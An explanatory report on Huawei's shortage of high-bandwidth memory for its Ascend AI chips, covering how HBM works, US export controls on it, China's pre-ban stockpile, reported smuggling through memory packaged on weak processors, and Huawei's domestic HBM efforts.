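# Huawei's request that AI chip customers find their own high-bandwidth memory

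## What high-bandwidth memory does in an AI chip

In early November 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Huawei had asked some buyers of its Ascend AI chips to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component of the chips. According to the article, as summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), US export rules bar Samsung and SK Hynix, the two South Korean companies that make most of the world's HBM, from selling it to China, and Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough of it.

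Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and electronics, is also the country's leading designer of AI chips. It designs the Ascend line but does not manufacture the processors. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them for the current generation, the Ascend 950, and other companies supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chip sellers do not usually ask their customers to find parts, and the reasons have to do partly with how HBM is built into a chip and partly with how language models use it.

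### The structure of HBM

HBM is made from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A manufacturer piles up several DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon) and connects them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. The finished unit, called a stack, has a base die at the bottom that passes data between the DRAM dies and the processor.

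HBM gets its speed from width. Each DRAM die in the stack serves its own share of the data lines, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains, so the dies work as separate channels and together keep all the lines busy. The bandwidth of a stack, meaning the amount of data a processor can read from it per second, is then a simple product:

bandwidth = number of data lines × speed of each line

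An HBM3 stack has 1,024 lines, each carrying up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of about 6,550 gigabits, or 819 gigabytes (GB), per second. The next table gives the bandwidth per stack for the four generations that matter in Huawei's case. The figures come from a longer list in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), compiled by Google researchers Ma and Patterson.

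| Generation | Year introduced | Data lines | Bandwidth per stack | Most dies per stack | Largest stack | Nvidia chip that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB | A100 (5 stacks) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB | H100 (5 stacks) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 48 GB | B100 (8 stacks) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 64 GB | R100 (8 stacks) |

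These are nominal figures, and some products beat them. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, reported that Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 gigabits per second on each line. That works out to nearly 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) per stack.

Ordinary memory has far less bandwidth. Ma and Patterson compare a slower HBM4 stack, running at 6.4 gigabits per second per line, with a standard DDR5 server module. The stack delivers 1,638 GB per second and the module 51. Both run their lines at the same speed, so the 32-fold difference comes entirely from the number of lines, 2,048 against 64. The stack also moves about ten times as much data per watt.

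### Why nobody can add it later

A processor with eight HBM4 stacks needs more than 16,000 signal lines for data alone, and a circuit board cannot carry wires that fine or that close together. Chip designers therefore put the memory and the processor on an interposer, which is usually a flat piece of silicon that holds only dense copper wiring. In the usual layout, according to the research group Epoch AI, one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, lie on the interposer with the HBM stacks right beside them. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks. The word "chip" can mean either a single die or this whole assembly, and an "Ascend chip" is the assembly.

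A packaging plant bonds HBM stacks in place when it assembles the chip. Unlike a desktop PC, which has slots for memory modules, the package has no slot or spare position for adding a stack later, and there is no practical way to swap one. Removing a stack means heating the package until the solder softens, which warps or cracks many of them, according to the smuggling reports that Stan summarised.

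So a customer who supplies memory for an Ascend chip has to supply it before the chip can be assembled. Until the stacks arrive, Huawei has only logic dies, which it cannot sell as AI chips of that design, no matter how many SMIC makes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that shortages of HBM and packaging capacity have repeatedly limited the output of AI chips across the industry.

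### Prefill and decode

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. It handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The chip processes each user request in two stages that put quite different loads on the hardware.

The first stage is prefill, in which the chip processes the user's whole input. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can read a batch of weights from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. The chip does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads, so the speed of the logic dies usually limits how fast prefill runs. Training a model is similar in this respect.

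Decode, the second stage, produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights again. It also reads the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far to save the chip from recomputing them, and which grows as the conversation gets longer. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TileLens* that each weight moves from the memory to the logic die, is used in one small calculation and isn't needed again until the next step. The logic dies spend most of their time waiting for data. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) adds that they keep drawing power while they wait, so in this stage a designer gets more tokens from a given amount of electricity by using it for faster memory than for faster calculation.

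This imbalance has been growing for a long time. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The recent use of reasoning models makes the imbalance worse, because these models write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and every token of that reasoning requires a decode step.

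### A worked example

Take a model whose weights fill 70 GB, running on one chip for one user. Each token requires the chip to read the 70 GB once, which gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions that suit the comparison well, since they share the same logic die and differ mainly in memory. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s and the 950PR 1.6 TB/s, in Epoch AI's figures. (The 950PR probably contains no true HBM at all.)

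- At 4 TB/s, reading 70 GB takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 57 tokens a second.
- At 1.6 TB/s, the same reading takes about 44 milliseconds, and the ceiling is about 23 tokens a second.

On a single DDR5 module, for what it's worth, the user would wait well over a second for each token.

If each weight takes up one byte, the model has 70 billion weights. Each needs a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 140 billion operations per token. The 950DT can do about a million billion such operations a second at that precision, so the logic die is computing for roughly 0.14 of the 17.5 milliseconds each token takes, or less than 1% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore nearly double the speed of this user's answer, while doubling the speed of the logic die would make almost no difference.

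This simplified example ignores the KV cache and all other memory traffic and assumes the chip reaches its full rated bandwidth, so a real chip would fall somewhat short of these ceilings. It also assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. This raises the ceiling for a single user, but the memory still has to hold all the weights.

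The biggest simplification here is assuming a single user. Operators normally serve many requests in a batch, so the chip reads the weights once and applies them to one token from each user. This helps a lot, but each user adds a KV cache that the chip has to store and read at every step. The 950DT holds 144 GB, so 70 GB of weights leave 74 GB, enough for 37 users if each cache takes 2 GB (an invented figure for illustration). Each step then reads the entire memory, which takes 36 milliseconds and produces 37 tokens, or about 1,030 tokens a second in total. The 950PR, with 128 GB, has room for 29 such users and needs 80 milliseconds per step, for a total of about 360 tokens a second.

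So batching multiplies the output of both chips and slightly widens the gap between them, to nearly three to one. Even in these full batches, the arithmetic takes only about 5 milliseconds per step, so bandwidth still limits speed. Capacity now matters too, because it limits how many users fit in a batch.

A low-bandwidth chip is still useful for prefill, which suffers much less from slow memory than decode does. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for jobs that need the bandwidth. An operator can run prefill on one set of machines and decode on another, but cannot skip decode, because that step produces the answer.

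### Can a chip do without it?

The American companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without external DRAM by building chips that kept the weights in SRAM, a much faster memory that sits on the logic die itself. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon per byte, and language models soon became too large for it. Both companies later had to add external DRAM, as Ma and Patterson recount.

High-bandwidth flash, an emerging technology, stacks the type of memory found in solid-state drives, much as HBM stacks DRAM. A stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as a current HBM4 stack, and deliver data about as quickly once a read begins. But flash wears out with repeated writing, and each read takes microseconds to begin, compared with a small fraction of a microsecond for DRAM. These limits might be acceptable for weights, which do not change while a model is running, but they rule out storing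 the KV cache, which changes with every token. In the design that Ju and colleagues simulated, the flash holds the weights and ordinary HBM next to it holds everything else. Flash of this kind could therefore reduce the amount of HBM a chip needs, but the chip would still need some.

### Who makes it

Three companies share nearly the whole HBM market. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix took 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

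Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported that the investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based the estimates on South Korean export statistics for the regions where the two companies have their plants, so they are much rougher than figures from the companies' accounts. The ranking makes little difference to a buyer in China, because the two Korean companies hold most of the market either way and the third supplier is American.

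The list is so short partly because HBM is difficult to make, and it gets harder as the stacks grow taller. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, which Ma and Patterson attribute to the difficulty of manufacturing and packaging taller stacks of denser dies. Ordinary DRAM got cheaper over roughly the same period.

China's main hope for a domestic supply of HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. Growth in ordinary memory raised CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research, but Counterpoint does not list it among the sellers of HBM. Without a domestic supply, Chinese chip designers depended on foreign stacks when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, first restricted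 sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

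## The 2024 US ban and the stockpile bought before it

Huawei lost most of its foreign chip suppliers four years before the United States restricted HBM. In May 2019, BIS put the company and 68 of its affiliates abroad on the Entity List, which names organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. Anyone who sends a listed company goods covered by US export regulations needs a licence. At first, the listing left Huawei's memory supply largely intact, because chips made in South Korea usually fell outside those regulations.

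BIS extended its reach in 2020 through the foreign direct product rule, which lets it regulate certain items made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment as though they were American. The May 2020 version covered only items that Huawei had "produced or developed", according to EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Imposes New Restrictions on Huawei*, so a memory maker could still sell Huawei its standard products. BIS dropped that condition in August 2020 with its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*. A seller then needed a licence if it knew that a foreign-made item would end up in Huawei's equipment, or that Huawei had any role in the deal. The State Department wanted to stop Huawei from getting around the law with "off-the-shelf" chips, according to the law firm White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*,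 and standard memory is sold off the shelf.

SK Hynix stopped supplying Huawei in autumn 2020, according to The Korea Times (2023). It has had to say so repeatedly because its memory keeps turning up in Huawei's products, including the Mate 60 Pro smartphone in 2023. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart several Ascend 910C chips and found components from Samsung and SK Hynix. The news portal GMX carried a statement in which SK Hynix responded that it had "ceased all transactions with Huawei" after the 2020 restrictions. SK Hynix told The Information in November 2026 that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, as Stan noted. Samsung also denies having done business with Huawei since the restrictions began.

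These finds do not contradict what the two companies said. The 2020 rule concerned Huawei and its affiliates, so other Chinese companies could still buy HBM from South Korea, and a buyer could then pass it to Huawei. That required a US licence, because the rule also covers transfers within China, but the South Korean seller might never learn of the transfer.

### The December 2024 rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on HBM itself on 2 December 2024. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), fills about 40 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and deals mostly with chipmaking equipment. The rule took effect the day it was announced, but companies did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December.

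BIS argued that advanced AI chips need HBM and that China's own chips relied on imports of it. Earlier US rules had covered finished AI chips and the machines for making them, but a Chinese company could still buy this ingredient freely. The new rule restricts any HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²), which BIS defines as follows:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

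BIS set the limit on bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers switch, at little extra cost, to a larger number of smaller stacks, each just under the limit. Halving both a stack's area and its bandwidth leaves its density unchanged. Manufacturers also can't avoid the rule by departing from the industry's HBM standards, because it covers any DRAM above the threshold. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that threshold.

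An example shows by how much. The Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory and twice the bandwidth of the 950PR, in Epoch AI's figures, which makes 3.2 TB/s. If its stacks hold 16 GB each, there are eight of them, and each supplies 400 GB per second. BIS does not give the area of a stack, but an HBM2E stack measures roughly 10 by 11 millimetres:

400 GB/s ÷ 110 mm² ≈ 3.6 GB/s/mm²

This is nearly twice the limit, even though this generation of memory dates from 2019. The stack would have to cover 200 square millimetres to get down to the limit, so its exact area hardly matters. An HBM3 stack, with about the same area and twice the bandwidth, reaches more than 7.

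Some published accounts give the wrong threshold for the ban. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that the controls applied to anything more advanced than HBM2E, which would have left HBM2E itself legal. The text of the rule does not support this, and if HBM2E had stayed legal, it would be hard to explain why it made up most of the memory that Chinese buyers rushed to get that December. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gave the threshold as 3.3 GB/s/mm², which the rule uses as the limit for an exception.

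### Why it applies to Korean companies, and who can get a licence

US law applies to HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix on the same principle that BIS used against Huawei in 2020: foreign-made goods can be controlled if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment. A separate foreign direct product rule has covered advanced computing chips bound for China since October 2022. The December 2024 rule extended it to HBM, as the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024) explains.

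A memory maker can hardly avoid using American tools. The American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials are among the main suppliers of the machines that etch through-silicon vias and fill them with metal, according to Epoch AI. Discussing another provision in the same document, BIS presumes that any chip in the world has passed through at least one American tool.

The "ban" is a licence requirement. It covers shipments to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as well as shipments anywhere else if the exporter knows that the recipient or its parent is headquartered in one of those places. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid it by taking delivery in Singapore. By default, BIS approves applications for companies from elsewhere, such as a European firm with a factory in China, and refuses the rest, so Huawei and anyone buying on its behalf had little reason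 to apply.

One exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, lets exporters from the United States and allied countries send memory to packaging plants in China without a licence if its bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s/mm². By the estimate above, even HBM2E is slightly too fast to qualify. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory without going through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the plant. A plant that does not belong to a US or allied company must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must find out why before shipping anything more to that plant or that designer, and must tell BIS within 60 days if it cannot.

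The December 2024 rule also made it harder for China to produce HBM itself. It restricted machines for etching through-silicon vias and changed the definition of advanced DRAM, which had depended on the size of the features on each die. Manufacturers could fit in more memory by stacking dies without shrinking the features, so BIS replaced the old test with limits on memory cell size and memory per square millimetre.

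### The note on co-packaged chips

Finished AI chips also contain HBM, but the new threshold does not apply to them. According to a technical note, the control "does not cover co-packaged integrated circuits with both HBM and logic", provided that "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". BIS judges these packages by their processing performance, under older rules for AI chips.

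Under the note, the exemption does not cover HBM that is "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" with a physical layer, the circuits that send and receive signals over the wires. Every HBM stack already sits on a base die that does roughly this job, so without the clause an exporter could have argued that any stack was a package of memory and logic. The clause also rules out the easiest way to evade the control, which is to attach a stack to a simple controller.

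The older rules measure a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A data-centre chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800 and needs a licence. Between 1,600 and 4,800, whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance per square millimetre of logic. These controls do not apply to chips that score below 1,600, which is equivalent to 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about a tenth of what an Nvidia H100 can do.

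Memory does not count towards a processor's score. A processor that scores 1,000 could therefore be packaged with eight stacks of the newest HBM and exported to China without a licence under these provisions, as long as processing was still the package's dominant function. The same eight stacks would need a licence if shipped on their own.

BIS had reasons for leaving this open. Its stated concern was HBM sold as a separate product, which a Chinese company could build into its own AI chip. BIS reasoned that once the memory is inside another company's chip, the controls on that chip are enough, because a fast chip needs a licence anyway and a slow one is of limited use for advanced AI. Applying the HBM controls to memory in every package would also have restricted products that have little to do with AI, such as the consumer electronics BIS mentions, and chips that the United States had chosen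 to leave on sale. One such chip was Nvidia's H20, which combined a fairly slow processor with a lot of HBM. Nvidia had designed it to fit within the performance limits and was selling it legally in China at the time.

This reasoning has a weak point, which is that it assumes the memory will stay in the package. BIS plainly had diversion in mind when it wrote the licence exception, which requires a count of the stacks going in and coming out, but it required no such count under the exemption for finished chips. Exporters later used that exemption to get memory into China on processors that nobody wanted.

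It is doubtful that the exemption ever covered such packages. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that it is hard to call processing the dominant function of a package when nearly all its value lies in the memory. This reading of the words seems right, but the note doesn't say how to decide which function dominates. Exporters also normally classify their own goods, so a customs officer would see a package declared as a processor that does process data, if slowly.

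### The rush before 31 December

The press had reported for months that restrictions on HBM were coming. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung had failed to become a supplier for the leading Western AI chips and instead sold its HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. They estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, about 7 million of them between the announcement on 2 December and the compliance date. They put the total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million.

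If the estimate is right, more than half the stockpile reached China after the US government announced the ban. Seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each, before losses in packaging. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes when it estimates smuggled memory, the stacks would have cost about $1.7 billion. Samsung could hardly have made so many in a month on top of its other orders, so much of the shipment presumably came from existing stock.

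The December 2024 rule did not prohibit these sales, because compliance was not yet required. The 2020 rule did prohibit them if Samsung knew the memory was going to Huawei, and in US export law "knowledge" includes having reason to know. There is no record of what Samsung knew about its customers' plans. The onward transfers to Huawei would have needed a licence regardless of what Samsung knew.

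BIS staggers its compliance dates to give companies time to classify their products and adjust to new requirements, which is reasonable for a rule that affects thousands of kinds of equipment. But HBM is compact and easy to store, so the extra weeks mainly helped buyers stock up. Similarly, Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new US controls on chipmaking machines only after about six months, if at all, and that Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. Immediate enforcement would probably have kept some of the 7 million stacks out of China, but not necessarily all of them, since buyers who expected a ban could have ordered earlier.

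### How reliable the numbers are

Only one estimate of the stockpile's size is in circulation, the SemiAnalysis total of 13 million stacks. TechRadar repeats the SemiAnalysis figures. Epoch AI gives "more than 10 million" stacks, but the notes to its analysis start from the same 13 million, at 16 GB each. Teardowns of the 910C support the estimate by confirming where the memory came from, but a few opened chips cannot show how many stacks Huawei had.

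The two groups differ on dates. Epoch AI treats all 13 million stacks as purchases from the last months of 2024. Patel and colleagues include "other providers and methods of shipment" in their total and describe HBM reaching China after the ban as well, so some of their 13 million may have arrived in 2025. The 11.4 million stacks from Samsung make up most of the total in both accounts.

Patel and colleagues estimate that the memory could supply 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which is 13 million stacks divided by eight per chip. This assumes that Huawei got every stack and that none broke during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the memory and that 80% of it ended up in working chips, which would reduce the number to about 1.04 million.

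To find out how much was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI subtracts the memory that Huawei had already used. The steps, worked out from its published assumptions, are these:

| Step | Memory |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 166 million GB |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each), including packaging losses | 122 million GB |
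| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 million GB |

After the same packaging losses, the remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The remainder is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions change it a lot. It would supply 410,000 chips if Huawei's share was 90%, but only 150,000 if it was 70%. An error in the original 13 million would have a similar effect.

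The estimates are therefore a better guide to the stockpile's size than to when it would run out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use up the last of it during 2026.

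## Chips built from the stockpile in 2025, and memory exported on weak processors

Huawei used up much of its stockpiled memory in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company produced 800,000 Ascend chips that year, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. Writing for SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues put Ascend output at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and reject a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. The two estimates are close but probably not independent, because Epoch AI's model of Huawei's memory starts from the SemiAnalysis figure for the stockpile.

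SemiAnalysis counts 653,000 Ascend 910Cs among the 2025 chips, and the rest were mostly the older 910B. A 910C has two large logic dies and a 910B has one, so the year's output needed about 1.46 million dies. SMIC was making some by then, but Huawei also had a large stock from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's leading contract chipmaker, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. Patel and colleagues count 2.9 million TSMC dies. They write that Huawei got them through a company called Sophgo, which bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at just over 2 million, which would still have covered all of 2025's output.

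Huawei connects these chips in large numbers to make up for their individual weakness. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), it does almost twice as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 but draws 4.1 times the power. This approach also uses a lot of memory, since each system contains 3,072 stacks of HBM, eight per chip.

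### Was memory already the limit?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that a shortage of HBM was already limiting Huawei's output. They estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascend chips that year, instead of 805,000, if it had enough memory for every logic die.

Huawei's shortage is plausible despite a stockpile of 13 million stacks, but only if the 2024 chips count against the stockpile. A 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks and a 910B needs four, so the 2025 chips contain only about 5.8 million. The 2024 chips needed at least 2 million more, some of which may have come from the same supply. If a fifth of the memory was also wasted in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, the two years together used 9.8 million stacks. Huawei did not own the whole stockpile. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on the export controls, names the internet company Baidu as another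 buyer. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million stacks, which would have left it very little by the end of 2025.

### What the teardown can show

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had obtained an Ascend 910C and finished its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found logic dies made by TSMC as well as the Samsung and SK Hynix components. According to a fuller copy of Bloomberg's article, the memory was HBM2E, and the Samsung and SK Hynix components came from different samples. Huawei was apparently building the same product with memory from either company.

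The chips themselves are the best physical evidence in this case. Analysts who open one can count the memory stacks and identify each die's maker and generation from its markings, circuit layout and manufacturing process. Sometimes they can also tell roughly when a part was made. But they can't tell from the silicon who bought it or when. Another Chinese company could have bought an HBM2E stack legally before the ban and passed it to Huawei, or a workshop could have removed the same stack from another package in 2025. The memory dies would look identical either way, although a removed stack might still have traces of its first solder.

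Sources disagree about how Huawei obtained the logic dies. KevinK's post on the industry forum SemiWiki, *TechInsights Teardown*, describes them in its title as dies "from 2020", when TSMC could still supply Huawei for part of the year. Patel and colleagues trace them to the Sophgo purchases, which Huawei would have needed only after that supply ended. Identifying the dies as TSMC's doesn't settle which account is right. GMX took the teardown as a sign that Huawei was using stockpiled parts, which is probably right, but the evidence for it is the size of the stockpile rather than the teardown.

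Sampling is also a problem. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that every Ascend 910B and 910C acquired by TechInsights, the US government and others had TSMC dies, but they did not say how many chips that was. Even if a third of all these chips had SMIC dies, a random sample of five would contain only TSMC dies 13% of the time, and a sample of ten would about 2% of the time. The samples were hardly random, either, since the first chips to reach a laboratory tend to come from early production.

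### From CoAsia to Faraday to China

In the same April article, Patel and colleagues alleged that some HBM was still reaching China despite the ban. They said the route began with CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, which shipped HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other companies. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL (Siliconware Precision Industries) mount the memory next to a cheap logic die made on a roughly decade-old 16-nanometre process. Faraday then sent the packages to China, where the buyers could melt the solder and recover the HBM.

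Patel and colleagues called the export "technically allowed". Under the HBM control, CoAsia could deliver the memory to a Taiwanese company without a licence. Once SPIL had bonded the memory to a logic die, the product was a co-packaged chip, and its processor would probably score far too low to need a licence. Removing the stack in China recovered memory that the exporter could not have sent there directly.

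The exemption requires processing to be the package's dominant function, a condition these exports may have failed. A slow processor could arguably meet it, but one that doesn't work could not. In April, Patel and colleagues described a cheap logic die, but in September they wrote of "non-functional chips with HBM". If the later description is accurate, the packages never qualified for the exemption and the exports were illegal.

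The 2020 rule on Huawei also applied, regardless of how the HBM control classified the package. An otherwise lawful export of memory on a weak processor would therefore have been unlawful if Faraday knew that Huawei was the real customer.

### Faraday's denial

Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." If that were true, the scheme would have been pointless.

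Wang's claim has some basis in ordinary packaging practice. The solder under an HBM stack usually melts at around 220 °C, and packaging plants also fill the gap beneath the stack with a resin that hardens and does not melt again. Removing the stack means breaking that bond without cracking the very thin dies. But Patel and colleagues thought that the packages they described used weak, low-temperature solder so that the memory would come off easily. Some solders of that kind melt below 140 °C, and a packaging plant could simply leave out the resin. Even if nobody can recover HBM from a normal AI chip, it might be recoverable from a package designed this way.

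Later reports make the general claim hard to defend. In November 2026, anonymous sources told The Information that workshops in Shenzhen were prying off stacks for resale, despite losing many to heat damage. So recovery seems wasteful but possible. These reports don't prove that anyone took apart Faraday's packages in 2025, because they concern other companies and a newer generation of memory. The detail about weak solder is the least certain part of the original accusation, and Patel and colleagues introduced it with "We think".

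### What Faraday's accounts add

Patel and colleagues cited CoAsia's revenue as evidence for their account. It rose sharply at the start of 2025, just after the ban took effect, and so did Faraday's. The figures in the table come from two Faraday Technology press releases, *Faraday Reports Full Year 2024 Results* (2025) and *Faraday Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025), and two summaries by the financial data company Quartr, *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) and *Faraday Technology (3035) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025). For three of the quarters, gross profit is revenue multiplied by gross margin.

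| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ million) | Gross margin | Gross profit (NT$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 2,953 | 42.8% | 1,264 |
| Q1 2025 | 7,438 | 20.3% | 1,508 |
| Q2 2025 | 4,512 | 24.2% | 1,092 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,236 | 33.2% | 1,074 |

In the first quarter of 2025, Faraday's revenue rose by NT$4,485 million from the previous quarter, but its gross profit rose by only NT$244 million, or about 5% of the extra revenue. That is much less than a company earns from selling its own design work, and much like what it would earn from buying an expensive component, having it packaged and reselling it at a small markup.

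That could also describe a legitimate business. Faraday arranges the production of other companies' chips, and if an AI customer wanted HBM in its package, Faraday might have bought the memory and included it in the bill. In April 2024, eight months before the ban, Faraday's president told investors that demand for advanced packaging was driving its AI business and that growth would pick up in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2024). Faraday later attributed the increase to mass production and advanced packaging.

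The growth did not last. Faraday Technology's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports record revenue of NT$18.0 billion, up 63%, but two thirds of it came in the first half of the year. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves about NT$2.8 billion for the fourth, slightly less than a year earlier. Either a single large order that ended in the spring or a smuggling route that closed once SemiAnalysis had exposed it could explain this. The accounts do not identify the customers, so it is not possible to tell from them which explanation is correct.

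Faraday's revenue allows a rough estimate of how much memory could have passed through the company. Revenue in the first two quarters of 2025 exceeded the level of late 2024 by about NT$6 billion, or $187 million at the exchange rate in Faraday's press release. If all of that paid for HBM at Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, or $240 for a 16 GB stack, it would have bought about 780,000 stacks, enough for 98,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Those stacks would equal 6% of the stockpile, or 12% at half the price. Even on generous assumptions, then, the Faraday route only supplemented the memory that Huawei had bought before the ban.

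Epoch AI seems to allow for more smuggling than this. It estimates that the remaining stockpile and the memory smuggled in 2025 could support about 430,000 more 910Cs. Under its assumptions, the stockpile would support roughly 280,000 of these. The other 150,000 would need 1.5 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses, which is about twice as many as Faraday's extra revenue would buy at the same price.

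### How far the flow stopped

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they believed the CoAsia and Faraday shipments had ended, with revenue "returning to normal". They credited their own efforts to disclose the scheme, privately in late January and publicly in April. Faraday's revenue in the table fits this timing, as it fell in both quarters after the first. They also warned that HBM could still be reaching China from other sources.

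Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list on 14 June 2025, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025). This made direct sales to either company harder, but an unlisted intermediary could still place an order, much as Sophgo had done with TSMC.

In February 2026, AI Frontiers described the breach as contained. It was repeating SemiAnalysis's judgement, which it cited along with the same evidence from company revenues, so this should not count as a second opinion. AI Frontiers thought further diversion of HBM was likely, because foreign stacks were so much better and more plentiful than Chinese ones, and it doubted that BIS had the resources to stop it. It also still wanted BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules.

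Normal revenue at two companies is decent evidence that those two had stopped, but much weaker evidence that the method was no longer in use. Any chip designer with access to HBM and a packaging plant could copy it as long as the exemption remained in place. By November 2026, a similar technique had "begun to catch on among smugglers", according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*.

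## Huawei's own memory and China's HBM makers, 2025 to 2026

Huawei started looking for a Chinese source of HBM before the ban. In 2024, The Information cited two people close to Huawei as saying that the company was leading a government-funded group of Chinese semiconductor companies that aimed to produce HBM by 2026. Other Chinese chip designers could still buy from Samsung at the time, but the 2020 rule had already cut Huawei off, so it had more reason than most to want a domestic supply.

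Huawei said little in public about its AI chips for years after the 2019 sanctions. Then, on 18 September 2025, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, presented a chip roadmap at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. In the speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), he announced "two proprietary HBMs", HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, for the Ascend 950.

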